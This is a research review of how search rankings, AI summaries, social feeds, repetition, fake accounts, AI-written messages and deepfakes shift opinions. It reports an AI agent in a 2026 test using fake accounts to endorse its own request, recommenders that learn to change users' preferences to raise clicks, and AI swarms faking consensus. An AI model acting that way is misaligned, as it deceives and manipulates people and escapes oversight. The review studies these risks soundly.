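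Even the size of the possible effect is uncertain. To estimate the largest winning margin a biased ranking could overturn, Epstein and Robertson multiplied the share of voters who are online, the share of those who are undecided, and the relative shift among the undecided. Values of 80%, 10% and 25% give a margin of 2% of the vote. Replacing the 25% with the 10.6% shift found in India gives about 0.8%. Brookings' *Can Search Results Swing an Election?* objects that not all voters research candidates through a search engine, and that the effect may vary among undecided voters. The calculation also assumes that the effect lasts until election day, which the experiments did not test. But real voters may see biased results many times, and *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, a later study from Epstein's laboratory, reports that repeated exposure enlarges the shift.

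### AI-written search summaries

An AI summary involves more selection than a ranking, because it includes only parts of the pages it draws on. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025 and found Google's AI summaries, called AI Overviews, in 7 countries in the first year and 229 in the second. Since the queries had not changed, the increase must have come from Google's policies or technology. The share of Covid queries that produced a summary rose from 1% to 66%. The paper notes that companies rarely announce such decisions.

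Aral and colleagues also found that AI search gave less varied answers than ordinary search, cited more low-credibility sources and linked less often to little-visited websites. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) found that AI-generated rankings similarly favour well-known brands.

People who see an AI summary in their search results seem to read less of anything else. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only about 1% of visits. The difference in clicks on search results remained after adjusting for the length and form of the query, but this was not an experiment. Google may show summaries mainly for questions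 that a few sentences can answer, and people would click less after those anyway.

Aral and colleagues describe a large experiment in which adding links and citations made people trust AI search results more, even when the citations were wrong or invented. Few people click on cited sources, so few will discover these mistakes.

The best evidence that summaries change attitudes is the trial by Xu and colleagues, in which a single summary moved attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries that stressed harms moved attitudes 0.26 scale points more when they appeared at the top of the page than in the middle (d = 0.17). For summaries that stressed benefits, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. Position had no significant effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported. Summaries that stressed benefits had more influence on people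 who knew little about the topic and on people who trusted AI.

It is less clear how much a summary adds to an already biased ranking. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022) tested a forerunner of AI summaries, a box with a direct answer above the search results. A biased ranking alone raised support for the favoured candidate by 44.1%. With a biased answer box added, the increase was 48.7%, a difference that chance could easily explain. But people who saw the box opened 21% fewer results. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), which reviews earlier research, also reports that direct answers satisfy users and discourage them from looking further. A summary may therefore influence people partly by reducing how much else they read.

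### Experiments with social media feeds

A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. An algorithmic feed reorders these posts and often adds posts from other accounts, usually based on how likely the person is to react to them.

Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) used Facebook's feed to study emotional contagion, the spread of emotions from one person to another. For one week in 2012, they reduced the number of positive or negative posts that 689,003 users saw, without asking for their specific consent. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words in their own posts and slightly more negative ones. Reducing negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest difference was about one word in a thousand, or d = 0.02. Word counts are a rough guide to mood, because people may match their friends' tone without feeling any different.

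During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to study more than 20,000 volunteers on Facebook and more than 20,000 on Instagram. They switched a random group on each platform from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but the researchers found no significant change in their political attitudes or polarisation.

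Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, changed the ranking of only one kind of content. They used a language model to find posts on X that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, then showed 1,256 volunteers either more or fewer of these posts for ten days. Seeing more of them immediately increased sadness and anger. It also made people feel colder towards the other party, while seeing fewer made people feel warmer. In the version published in *Science* in 2025, each shift in warmth was a little over two points on a 100-point scale.

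*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment for comparing these results. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 active US users of X to use a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. About three-quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the experiment could test the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

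Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Across all the questions on policy and current events combined, opinions shifted by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these opinions, and neither switch changed partisanship or affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party).

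Gauthier and colleagues also recorded what the two feeds contained. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, compared with 3% for liberal posts. Posts from political activists were 27% more likely to appear, and posts from news organisations 58% less likely. People who switched to the algorithmic feed started following more conservative activists. They would have kept seeing those accounts after returning to a chronological feed, which could explain why switching the algorithm off did not reverse its effects.

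Another possible explanation is that people who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed differ from other users in ways that make them react differently. Gauthier and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, but they could not rule out differences in personality. The result also comes from one platform at one time.

### Why the results differ

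Part of the disagreement probably comes from whether participants were already using the algorithm when the experiment began. Guess and colleagues removed an algorithm from people who had already used it, perhaps for years, and who kept following the accounts they had found through it. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect when they removed the algorithm on X, but they did find one when they introduced it to people who had not been using it. An experiment that switches an algorithm off can therefore miss changes that the algorithm caused earlier.

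The measured effect of ranking also depends on the outcome studied. Party loyalty is hard to change in a few weeks, opinions about a recent news story are more flexible, and momentary feelings may be more flexible still. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked Twitter users how they felt after reading individual posts. Posts chosen by the engagement algorithm made them feel worse about their political opponents than posts from a chronological feed did. This does not show that the feeling lasted, and Guess and colleagues found no change in general attitudes when they asked weeks or months later.

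The studies also differ in how they changed the feed's content. Piccardi and colleagues moved only hostile posts, so the whole treatment pushed in one direction. Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. On Facebook, for example, the switch increased untrustworthy content but reduced uncivil content. X's algorithm in 2023 mostly favoured one side, and Gauthier and colleagues warn that an algorithm promoting both sides might have a different effect. Algorithms also change over time. An earlier audit, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* (2023), found that the platform amplified posts by far-left friends by about 22% for far-left users, although this estimate came from only 51 people and had a wide margin of error.

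The length of the experiments does not explain the pattern, since a ten-day experiment changed attitudes and a three-month one did not. All of them were short compared with the years people spend on these platforms, and they changed the feeds of only a small share of each platform's users. Milli and colleagues point out that a ranking algorithm can also change what people post, if angry posts reach a larger audience. That would affect the treatment and control groups alike, so comparing the two would not reveal it.

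### How a recommender can learn to change preferences

A recommender system predicts which items a user will click on or watch and selects items accordingly. It can improve its results by learning what the user likes, but also by changing what the user likes, even if nobody gives it that goal.

Suppose a video app makes one recommendation today and one tomorrow. A new user has a 60% chance of clicking on a documentary and a 50% chance of clicking on an angry political clip. The documentary leaves the user's tastes unchanged. The angry clip makes the user more interested in the dispute, which raises the chance that they click on a similar clip tomorrow to 80%.

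| Recommended today | Chance of a click today | Best chance of a click tomorrow | Expected clicks over two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Angry clip | 50% | 80% | 1.3 |

A system that maximises today's clicks will recommend the documentary, while one that maximises clicks over both days will learn to recommend the angry clip, because users who started with it clicked more in total. The second system can learn this solely from records of which sequences of recommendations led to more clicks, without a concept of preferences or a plan to change them.

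Krueger and colleagues analysed this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). "Auto-induced distributional shift" means that a system's own outputs change the data it later receives, for instance by changing its users. The incentive to cause such a shift is "hidden" if the system behaves as though it did not exist, but a change to the training process can reveal it. For example, engineers might train several versions of a recommender only on immediate clicks, then keep the version with the most clicks after a month. That choice could favour a version that changes its users, even though no version had a long-term goal. An auditor therefore needs to check how the company chooses between versions as well as the goal written into the recommender.

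In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to detect, before release, whether a recommender would change users' preferences in unwanted ways. Their method learns from data how users' preferences change, then predicts the changes a new recommender would cause. It compares these with "safe shifts", such as those that would occur if recommendations were random. In simulations, recommenders penalized for causing other shifts produced changes significantly closer to the safe ones.

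The method depends on judgements that data cannot settle. Someone has to decide which changes in people's tastes are acceptable, because tastes change as people learn, and a recommender that kept them fixed would not necessarily be better. Preferences also cannot be observed directly, so Carroll and colleagues infer them from choices, using a model of how people choose. They suggest checking the model by how well it predicts behaviour, but a model could predict clicks well even if the inferred preferences were wrong, for example because some of the clicks came from habit.

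There is some evidence that deployed recommenders change their users. In the experiment on X, an algorithm changed people's political opinions and the accounts they followed, and it also increased engagement. But this does not show that the system had learned to change people because doing so increased engagement. An algorithm that promoted popular posts could have had the same effects by accident, as the documentary system in the example would if documentaries happened to change people's tastes. Evidence that systems can learn to do this comes from simulations and from laboratory games such as those of Dezfouli and colleagues, in which a system learned to steer players' choices.

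Evidence from other platforms is weaker. Gauthier and colleagues cite studies of Google's search engine and YouTube that found little sign of filter bubbles, in which algorithms show people ever more of what they already agree with. But a recommender could still change someone's preferences without narrowing what they see. To detect whether a recommender had learned to change preferences, researchers would need access to the company's training goals and its records of how users changed over months, which outsiders rarely have.

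## Repetition and the appearance of agreement

A feed can influence whether people believe a claim, even without offering reasons, by changing how often they see it and how popular it looks. People tend to rate a claim as truer if they have seen it before, to like things more as they become familiar, and to treat other people's apparent opinions as evidence. Someone who controls many accounts can use all three tendencies by repeating a claim through accounts that appear to belong to different people.

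### Repeated claims feel truer

Psychologists call the first tendency the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, such as obscure trivia. Later, they rate the truth of these statements mixed with new ones. The effect is the average rating of the repeated statements minus that of the new ones.

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 366 effects from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, they estimated an average Hedges' g of 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). Hedges' g is Cohen's d adjusted for small samples. If truth ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of this size puts about 64% of the ratings of repeated statements above the average for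 new ones.

The illusory truth effect held up much better after correction than the average effect of nudges did, although the two reviews used different methods. Still, Ye and colleagues cite a review in which a suspiciously high 96% of studies reported a significant effect, and few of the studies were preregistered. One preregistered study, *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021), analysed data from 567 people. On average, they rated the truth of repeated statements at 4.52 and new ones at 4.14. The effect appeared immediately and after a day, a week and a month, but shrank as the delay grew.

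The usual explanation is fluency, the ease with which people process information. A familiar statement is easier to read and understand, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. This is often a sensible shortcut, because true statements tend to come up more often than any particular false one, but it fails when somebody deliberately repeats a false statement.

Repeating a statement increases belief in it, but each repetition adds less than the one before. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. Truth ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from one exposure to two adds about as much as going from eight to sixteen. A thousand posts seen by the same few people may therefore achieve little more than ten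 posts would, which makes the number of posts in a campaign a poor guide to its effect.

### What weakens the effect

The size of the effect depends heavily on the material and on what people do when they first see it. The table gives the main comparisons from Ye and colleagues. They did not adjust these averages for other differences between the studies.

| Condition | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
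|---|---|---|
| Standard statements, such as trivia | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 |
| People simply read or hear the statements first | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 |
| People judge whether each statement is true first | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 |
| No warning before first exposure | 0.44 | 0.32 to 0.57 |
| General warning that some statements may be false | 0.34 | 0.25 to 0.43 |
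| No sign of whether a particular statement is true | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 |
| A sign that a particular statement is false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 |

For political misinformation, the estimate for headlines is a better guide than the overall average. The headline estimate is less than half the average, and the true value could be close to zero.

General warnings made no significant difference once Ye and colleagues accounted for the studies' other features. Telling people that a particular statement was false reversed the effect on average, so that they rated the repeated statement as less true than a new one. Feedback and information about an unreliable source seemed to work better than a simple label, but few studies compared them. Asking people to judge a statement's truth when they first saw it also reduced the effect, though this benefit seems to fade after about two days.

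Researchers disagree about whether repetition makes implausible claims more believable. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* lists evidence that it does, as it does for plausible claims, while Ye and colleagues note that it does not reliably do so for extremely implausible ones. The rating scale may explain part of the difference, because a small increase in belief is hard to detect when nearly everyone gives a statement the lowest possible rating.

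Repetition makes claims more believable even to people who know the relevant facts and to people who are paid for accurate answers. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports one example. But people who rate a repeated claim as slightly more credible may still reject it.

### Familiar things are liked more

The mere exposure effect concerns liking rather than belief. Robert Zajonc, the psychologist who named it in 1968, showed people nonsense words, unfamiliar written characters and photographs of strangers, some more often than others. People generally preferred the ones they had seen more often.

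Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis of 208 experiments found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking, which corresponds to a d of about 0.54 for two equal groups. That figure predates modern corrections for publication bias, so it is probably too high. A meta-analysis by Matthew Montoya and colleagues (2017) found that liking follows an inverted U, rising with the first exposures and eventually falling as people tire of the stimulus. Unlike truth ratings, liking can fall with too much repetition.

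Many of these experiments used things people had no prior opinion about, so they are better evidence about an unknown candidate's name than about a politician whom voters already dislike.

Repetition can also make an opinion look popular. Kimberlee Weaver and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the popularity of an opinion from its familiarity*, found that when one member of a group repeated an opinion, people thought more of the group shared it, even when they knew that only one person had spoken.

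### Conformity and social proof

Conformity means changing one's answer or behaviour to match a group. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The correct answer was obvious, but everyone else in the room was working for Asch, and on most rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. Participants agreed with the group on about a third of those rounds. People who answered alone almost never chose the wrong line.

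Some participants in Asch's conformity experiments began to doubt their own eyes. Others knew the right answer but did not want to stand out, and conformity fell sharply when participants could write their answers privately. Fake accounts probably work more through doubt than embarrassment, since someone reading comments alone has no group watching.

Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, combined 133 studies from 17 countries that used Asch's task. Conformity was higher in more collectivist countries, and in the United States it had declined since the 1950s. Save My Exams' *Two Key Studies of Cultural Dimensions*, a revision guide, gives Bond and Smith's average effects as 0.56 in France, 0.90 in the United States and 1.42 in Japan. All three are larger than the average illusory truth effect, but the measures differ, and participants in Asch's task faced a unanimous group in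 person and had to answer at once.

The basic result has held up. FORRT's *Conformity*, a teaching resource on replication, discusses a close replication by Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader (2023) with 210 people. Participants made errors in 33% of the rounds in which the group was wrong, and in 25% when they could earn money for correct answers. For political statements, which had no obviously correct answer, the conformity rate was 38%. Participants stated those opinions in front of the group, so the result does not show that they held them afterwards.

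Pressure to conform also depends on unanimity. When Asch gave participants one ally who answered correctly, they gave wrong answers only about a quarter as often. An online campaign can rarely silence every real person who disagrees, so it is unlikely to reproduce the full pressure of Asch's experiment.

Social proof is the use of other people's choices as evidence of what is good or correct. Online, it often appears as likes, star ratings and follower counts. These are easier to fake than a crowd gathered in person, and they condense many apparent opinions into one number.

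### False upvotes and downvotes

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested social proof on a real news discussion website. They randomly gave new comments one false upvote, one false downvote or no false vote, then followed the scores for five months.

A false upvote made later users 32% more likely to give a positive rating and raised the final score by 25% on average. The site's average score was 1.9, so the average gain was about half a point. Comments with a false upvote were also 30% more likely to reach a score of at least 10, according to Sinan Aral's *The Problem With Online Ratings* in MIT Sloan Management Review.

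False downvotes had no lasting effect on average. Some users followed them with downvotes of their own, but more users corrected them with upvotes, and the two reactions cancelled out, according to Taylor's 2013 *Science* paper on social influence bias. Friends of a comment's author were especially quick to correct a low score. On this site at least, false upvotes were more effective than false downvotes.

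Muchnik and colleagues also checked whether the false votes had only attracted different voters. The false votes increased turnout, but they also made people who usually voted negatively more likely to vote positively, which suggests that they changed some opinions.

Deleting a fake vote later may not undo its effect, because the real votes it encouraged remain. In 2013, Reddit introduced an option to hide the scores of new comments for a while, which removes the signal when an early vote has most influence. However, the experiment measured only how people rated comments, and someone may upvote a well-liked comment without adopting its view on immigration or tax.

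### What AI changes

Fake accounts are much older than generative AI, but convincing ones used to take a lot of work. If one employee can run 10 believable accounts, an operator needs 100 employees for 1,000 accounts. To save money, operators usually had many accounts post the same text on a schedule, which made them easy to detect. A language model can give each account its own style, interests and history, and keep these consistent for months.

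A claim probably still benefits from repetition when it is reworded. In the studies reviewed by Ye and colleagues, repeating a statement's meaning in different words worked at least as well as repeating it exactly, although only 16 of the 366 effects came from tests of reworded statements. A group of AI-run accounts could therefore repeat one claim without producing the matching posts that older detection systems look for.

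Distinct accounts also make agreement look more informative than it is. Suppose 11 people independently judge a yes-or-no question and each has a 70% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 92% of the time. If one person writes all 11 answers, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, and if that person wants to mislead, the number of answers is no evidence that they are right. A reader who cannot tell the two situations apart will trust the fake group too much.

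AI systems can also fake agreement to influence a single decision. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an AI agent in a July 2026 test used fake accounts to endorse its own request, but the attempt failed.

### The argument about AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) makes the best-known argument that these changes are dangerous. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

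Schroeder and colleagues are mainly concerned about synthetic consensus. A swarm of AI agents could introduce the same idea into several communities that rarely talk to one another, in language suited to each, then like and repeat the posts until the idea seemed widely supported. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people update their opinions more in response to their peers' apparent views than in response to evidence. Real users might then spread the idea themselves, and feed algorithms that reward engagement could show it to more people.

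Schroeder and colleagues describe other possible harms. Swarms could harass politicians or journalists until they withdrew from public life, or fill the web with text meant to end up in the training data of future AI models. People who learn about swarms might also start to dismiss real users as bots, and some operators might even welcome exposure for that reason.

Schroeder and colleagues present their argument as a forecast. They call the routes to harm "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms rank and moderate content, and they note that some users are already moving to smaller communities and verified news outlets. Experiments support the psychological steps in the argument, but under different conditions. Asch used a group in the same room, and Muchnik and colleagues added one vote to a comment. Neither experiment shows how much a swarm could change someone's political opinions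 over several months.

The main objection concerns distribution. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, told reporters in 2024 that AI helps operators write more and translate better but does not solve the problem of getting content to people in a credible way (reported by KQED). *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), by Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, had made the related argument that false content was already plentiful and that the limiting factor was how many people wanted it. Both objections predate the swarm article, and neither addresses agents that spend months building relationships in a community.

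The two sides could draw different conclusions from the Twitter campaign that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran around the 2016 US election. Research cited by Schroeder and colleagues found that just 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and it detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute these results to the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. But the concentration of the audience suggests that the campaign also had trouble reaching new people, and cheaper posts would not necessarily have solved that problem. The disagreement is about whether persistent, adaptive accounts can build an audience that mass-produced ones could not.

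### Observed influence campaigns

OpenAI's reports on campaigns that used its models offer some evidence. Many of the ratings in these reports use the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo designed to measure how far an operation spreads. In Category 1, content stays on one platform and within its original audience. In Category 4 it reaches mainstream media, in Category 5 prominent people amplify it, and in Category 6 it prompts a policy response or a call for violence.

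Early influence campaigns that used AI did poorly. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reports that none of the five operations OpenAI described in May 2024 scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which rates an operation's impact from 1 to 6. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described Chinese-origin campaigns that criticised US data centres and falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI found no evidence that these campaigns spread meaningfully beyond the operators' own activity.

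OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two operations that went further. A Russian group secretly ran a research organisation in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. An Iranian group invented seven journalists and offered their articles to online publications. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) and *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) give details of both. The table compares the two operations with the Chinese-origin campaign about ChatGPT data, which OpenAI assessed separately.

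| Activity | Content produced | Evidence of reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-origin posts about ChatGPT data | Social media posts with false claims | Little or no visible engagement with most posts | 1 |
| Iranian comments | Batches of comments in English and Persian | Few likes, views or replies | 2 |
| Iranian articles | Nearly 100 articles under seven invented names | Publication by about a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers | 4 |
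| Russian research centre | Research, fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings | Press coverage, fact-checks and official denials | 5 |

The Iranian case is the most useful comparison because the same operators used two methods. Their comments were easy to produce in bulk but attracted little attention. Their articles, of which there were fewer than 100, reached much larger potential audiences through publications that already had readers. This fits what OpenAI observed in 30 covert operations over two and a half years. Operations that got into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

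AI's contribution is harder to isolate. The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for a superior. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the centre's staff produced most of its original content. Those staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. OpenAI concluded that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. Polished English may have helped the Iranian group more, since editors had to find its articles credible enough to publish.

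High reach does not show that anyone changed their mind. An outlet's 2 million followers do not all read any one article, and a fact-check can bring a false claim to new people while correcting it. The operators' own accounts are also unreliable. OpenAI found that the Russian group took credit for events it had nothing to do with, and people reporting to a superior have a strong incentive to do this. None of these cases had a control group, so the ratings measure how far the content spread rather than whether it persuaded anyone.

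These campaigns are also a weak test of the swarm argument. None of them involved a large group of autonomous agents that build relationships and adapt over months, and the failure of bulk comments may not indicate how well accounts that behave like long-standing members of a community would work. OpenAI can describe only operations that used its models and that it detected. An operation running an open-weight model on its own computers would not appear in OpenAI's records, and the best-disguised swarms would be the hardest for anyone to detect.

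## One-way messages, images, voices and writing suggestions

A single message can change opinions even without repetition or fake supporters. People who receive a leaflet, an advertisement or a recorded voice message cannot question it, and the sender cannot adapt it to their objections. Generative AI has made such messages cheaper to produce in text, images, video and sound. It has also brought one-way influence into writing tools, through the text they suggest.

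### AI-written messages

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a 200-word message from an AI model moved political opinions about two-thirds as much as a conversation did. Larger models may not write much more persuasive messages. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 720 messages from 24 models on 25,982 people. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. The link between size and persuasion was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for whether a message was coherent and on topic. However, the models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers can improve a model without making it larger.

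Better wording may also make a message only slightly more persuasive. The review *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* found that the difference in persuasiveness between two versions of a message is usually small and varies a lot from case to case. Both versions could still have a substantial effect compared with no message.

Jones and Bergen describe two ways AI-written text could matter little. It might be no better than the best messages people already write, or both sides of a dispute might use it and cancel out each other's effect. But a campaign that could never afford skilled writers can now produce competent messages in large numbers. *Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI* cites a demonstration in which publicly available models rapidly produced 102 blog articles with tailored health disinformation. That figure measures output,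 not how many people would read or believe the articles.

### Why studies of tailoring disagree

Tailoring, also called microtargeting, means adapting a message to the recipient's age, politics, personality or other characteristics. Language models can tailor a message to each recipient, which would be far too expensive with human writers.

Some experiments have found a clear benefit from personalising messages. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven sub-studies with 1,788 people in total. Messages that ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more influential than messages it had not personalised. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) also found an advantage for political ads matched to personality.

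Other studies have found no clear advantage from tailoring messages to the reader. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 information about each participant and had it write a political message on the spot. The messages were persuasive, but tailored ones did no better on average than generic ones. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

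The results probably differ partly because the studies tailored messages to different attributes. Hackenburg and Margetts used demographic attributes, whereas the studies with positive results used psychological ones. Knowing that someone is a 45-year-old woman may reveal little about which argument for a carbon tax would convince her. Tailoring can help only if people respond differently to the same message, and *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that researchers dispute how often they do.

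The measured advantage of tailoring a message also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a generic message moves opinions by 5 points, a message that suits the reader by 6, and a message written for the opposite type of person by 3. The well-matched message has a 3-point advantage over the badly matched one but only a 1-point advantage over the generic one. The 1-point figure is the relevant one for a campaign that could send everyone the generic message.

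An advantage that small is hard to detect. For an 80% chance of finding a difference between two equal groups, researchers need roughly this many people in each:

16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, about 400 people per group are enough to show that a generic message beats no message by 5 points. Showing that tailoring the message adds 1 more point takes about 10,000 people per group, so a smaller trial could easily miss a real advantage of that size.

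Studies also measure different outcomes. Simchon and colleagues asked people how persuasive they found each ad, while other researchers measure whether people agree with the message's position afterwards. Someone can find an ad that suits their personality persuasive without changing their mind.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, accept that their experiment does not show that AI tailoring is ineffective. They tested one model with one prompting approach and expected later work to find advantages. *Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI* considers the recent evidence for tailoring stronger than the early evidence. However, Argyle and colleagues' result is also recent, and personalisation never added more than one point in the large dialogue experiments of 2025. The evidence so far suggests that tailoring sometimes adds a little to a message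 that would have worked reasonably well without it. A system with no personal data about its audience can therefore still be persuasive.

### Video compared with text

In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) tested the common expectation that video persuades far better than text because people can see the event for themselves. Their two experiments included 7,609 Americans and 72 clips, with political ads in one and popular YouTube clips about Covid-19 in the other. For each message, participants watched the video, read a detailed transcript that also described the images, or received nothing.

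The researchers distinguished between believing that someone said something and being persuaded by it, which people often confuse. For example, if a clip shows a senator calling for free college tuition, a viewer may be certain that the senator said it and still oppose the policy. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Political ads | Covid-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
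| Belief that the event happened, video compared with transcript | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message, video compared with transcript | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Agreement with the message, transcript compared with nothing | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Video made people noticeably more confident that an event was real but only slightly more likely to agree with the message. Across all the clips, the largest increase in agreement was smaller than the smallest increase in belief that the event was real.

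Wittenberg and colleagues suspect that video's true advantage over text may be smaller still, because a good article would probably persuade better than a transcript. But participants could not choose their format. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News (*Is watching believing?*) that video might catch more people's attention in a real feed. It could then change more minds in total while having nearly the same effect on each viewer as text.

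Images in a video can influence viewers more than on-screen text. *Is bad news on TV tickers good news?* reports an experiment in which adding images to a video about a politician changed viewers' ratings of the politician, while text running along the bottom had a very weak effect.

### Synthetic video

The clips in the 2021 experiments were genuine. A fabricated video could be less convincing if viewers sense that something is wrong with it. In one experiment in *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), viewers rated the credibility of an original video at 6.18 on average and that of a version with fully synthesised pictures and narration at 5.64, a difference of about half a standard deviation. They found the two versions about equally easy to process, so the synthetic one's lower credibility did not seem to come from being harder to follow.

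Other synthetic videos have persuaded people about as well as real ones. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) compared deepfakes, which are synthetic videos that appear to show someone doing or saying something they did not, with real recordings of the same scripts. In one experiment, a fictional social media influencer known for being vegan confessed to eating meat. Among people who received no warning, 88% of those who saw the deepfake and 83% of those who saw the real recording believed the confession because of the video. With fewer than 61 people in each group, this difference is not meaningful.

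These results do not necessarily conflict. People can give a lower credibility rating and still accept what the speaker says, particularly when they have no other information. The quality of synthetic video also varies and is improving, so a result from one set of clips may not apply to another.

### Warnings about deepfakes

The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who publishes a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. Disclosure would solve much of the problem if people disregarded videos they knew to be fake. Clark and Lewandowsky tested whether they do, using a video in which a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret, admitted taking a bribe. Some participants first read a warning that deepfakes exist, and others read a warning that this video had been flagged as a deepfake. The table shows how many people judged the official guilty and cited the video as a reason.

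| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 86% | 63% | 47% |
| Real recording | 90% | 82% | 66% |

The figure was 10% in a control group that saw the real recording with the confession obscured by background noise. The specific warning therefore removed roughly half of the deepfake's effect. Disbelief in the warning does not fully explain the remaining effect, because 45% of the people who received either warning and said the video was fake still relied on its content to conclude that the official was guilty.

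Warnings also reduced belief in the real recording. A guilty official could benefit from this by claiming that genuine footage is fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. The general warning did not make people significantly more likely to call the video a deepfake, but it still lowered their ratings of guilt. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against general warnings because they may spread distrust of all video.

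The fictional setting makes the remaining effect hard to interpret. Participants knew the official only from a short introduction and the video, and some may have treated the confession as part of the story even after learning that the video was fake. People judging a real official could also consider the official's record, a denial and perhaps an alibi. The groups were also small, with 34 to 48 people each.

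Larger experiments have since confirmed that warnings only partly help. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,250 people each. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run accident, and most then saw a deepfake of a witness who named a local politician as the driver. The video raised ratings of the politician's guilt, and a specific warning reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

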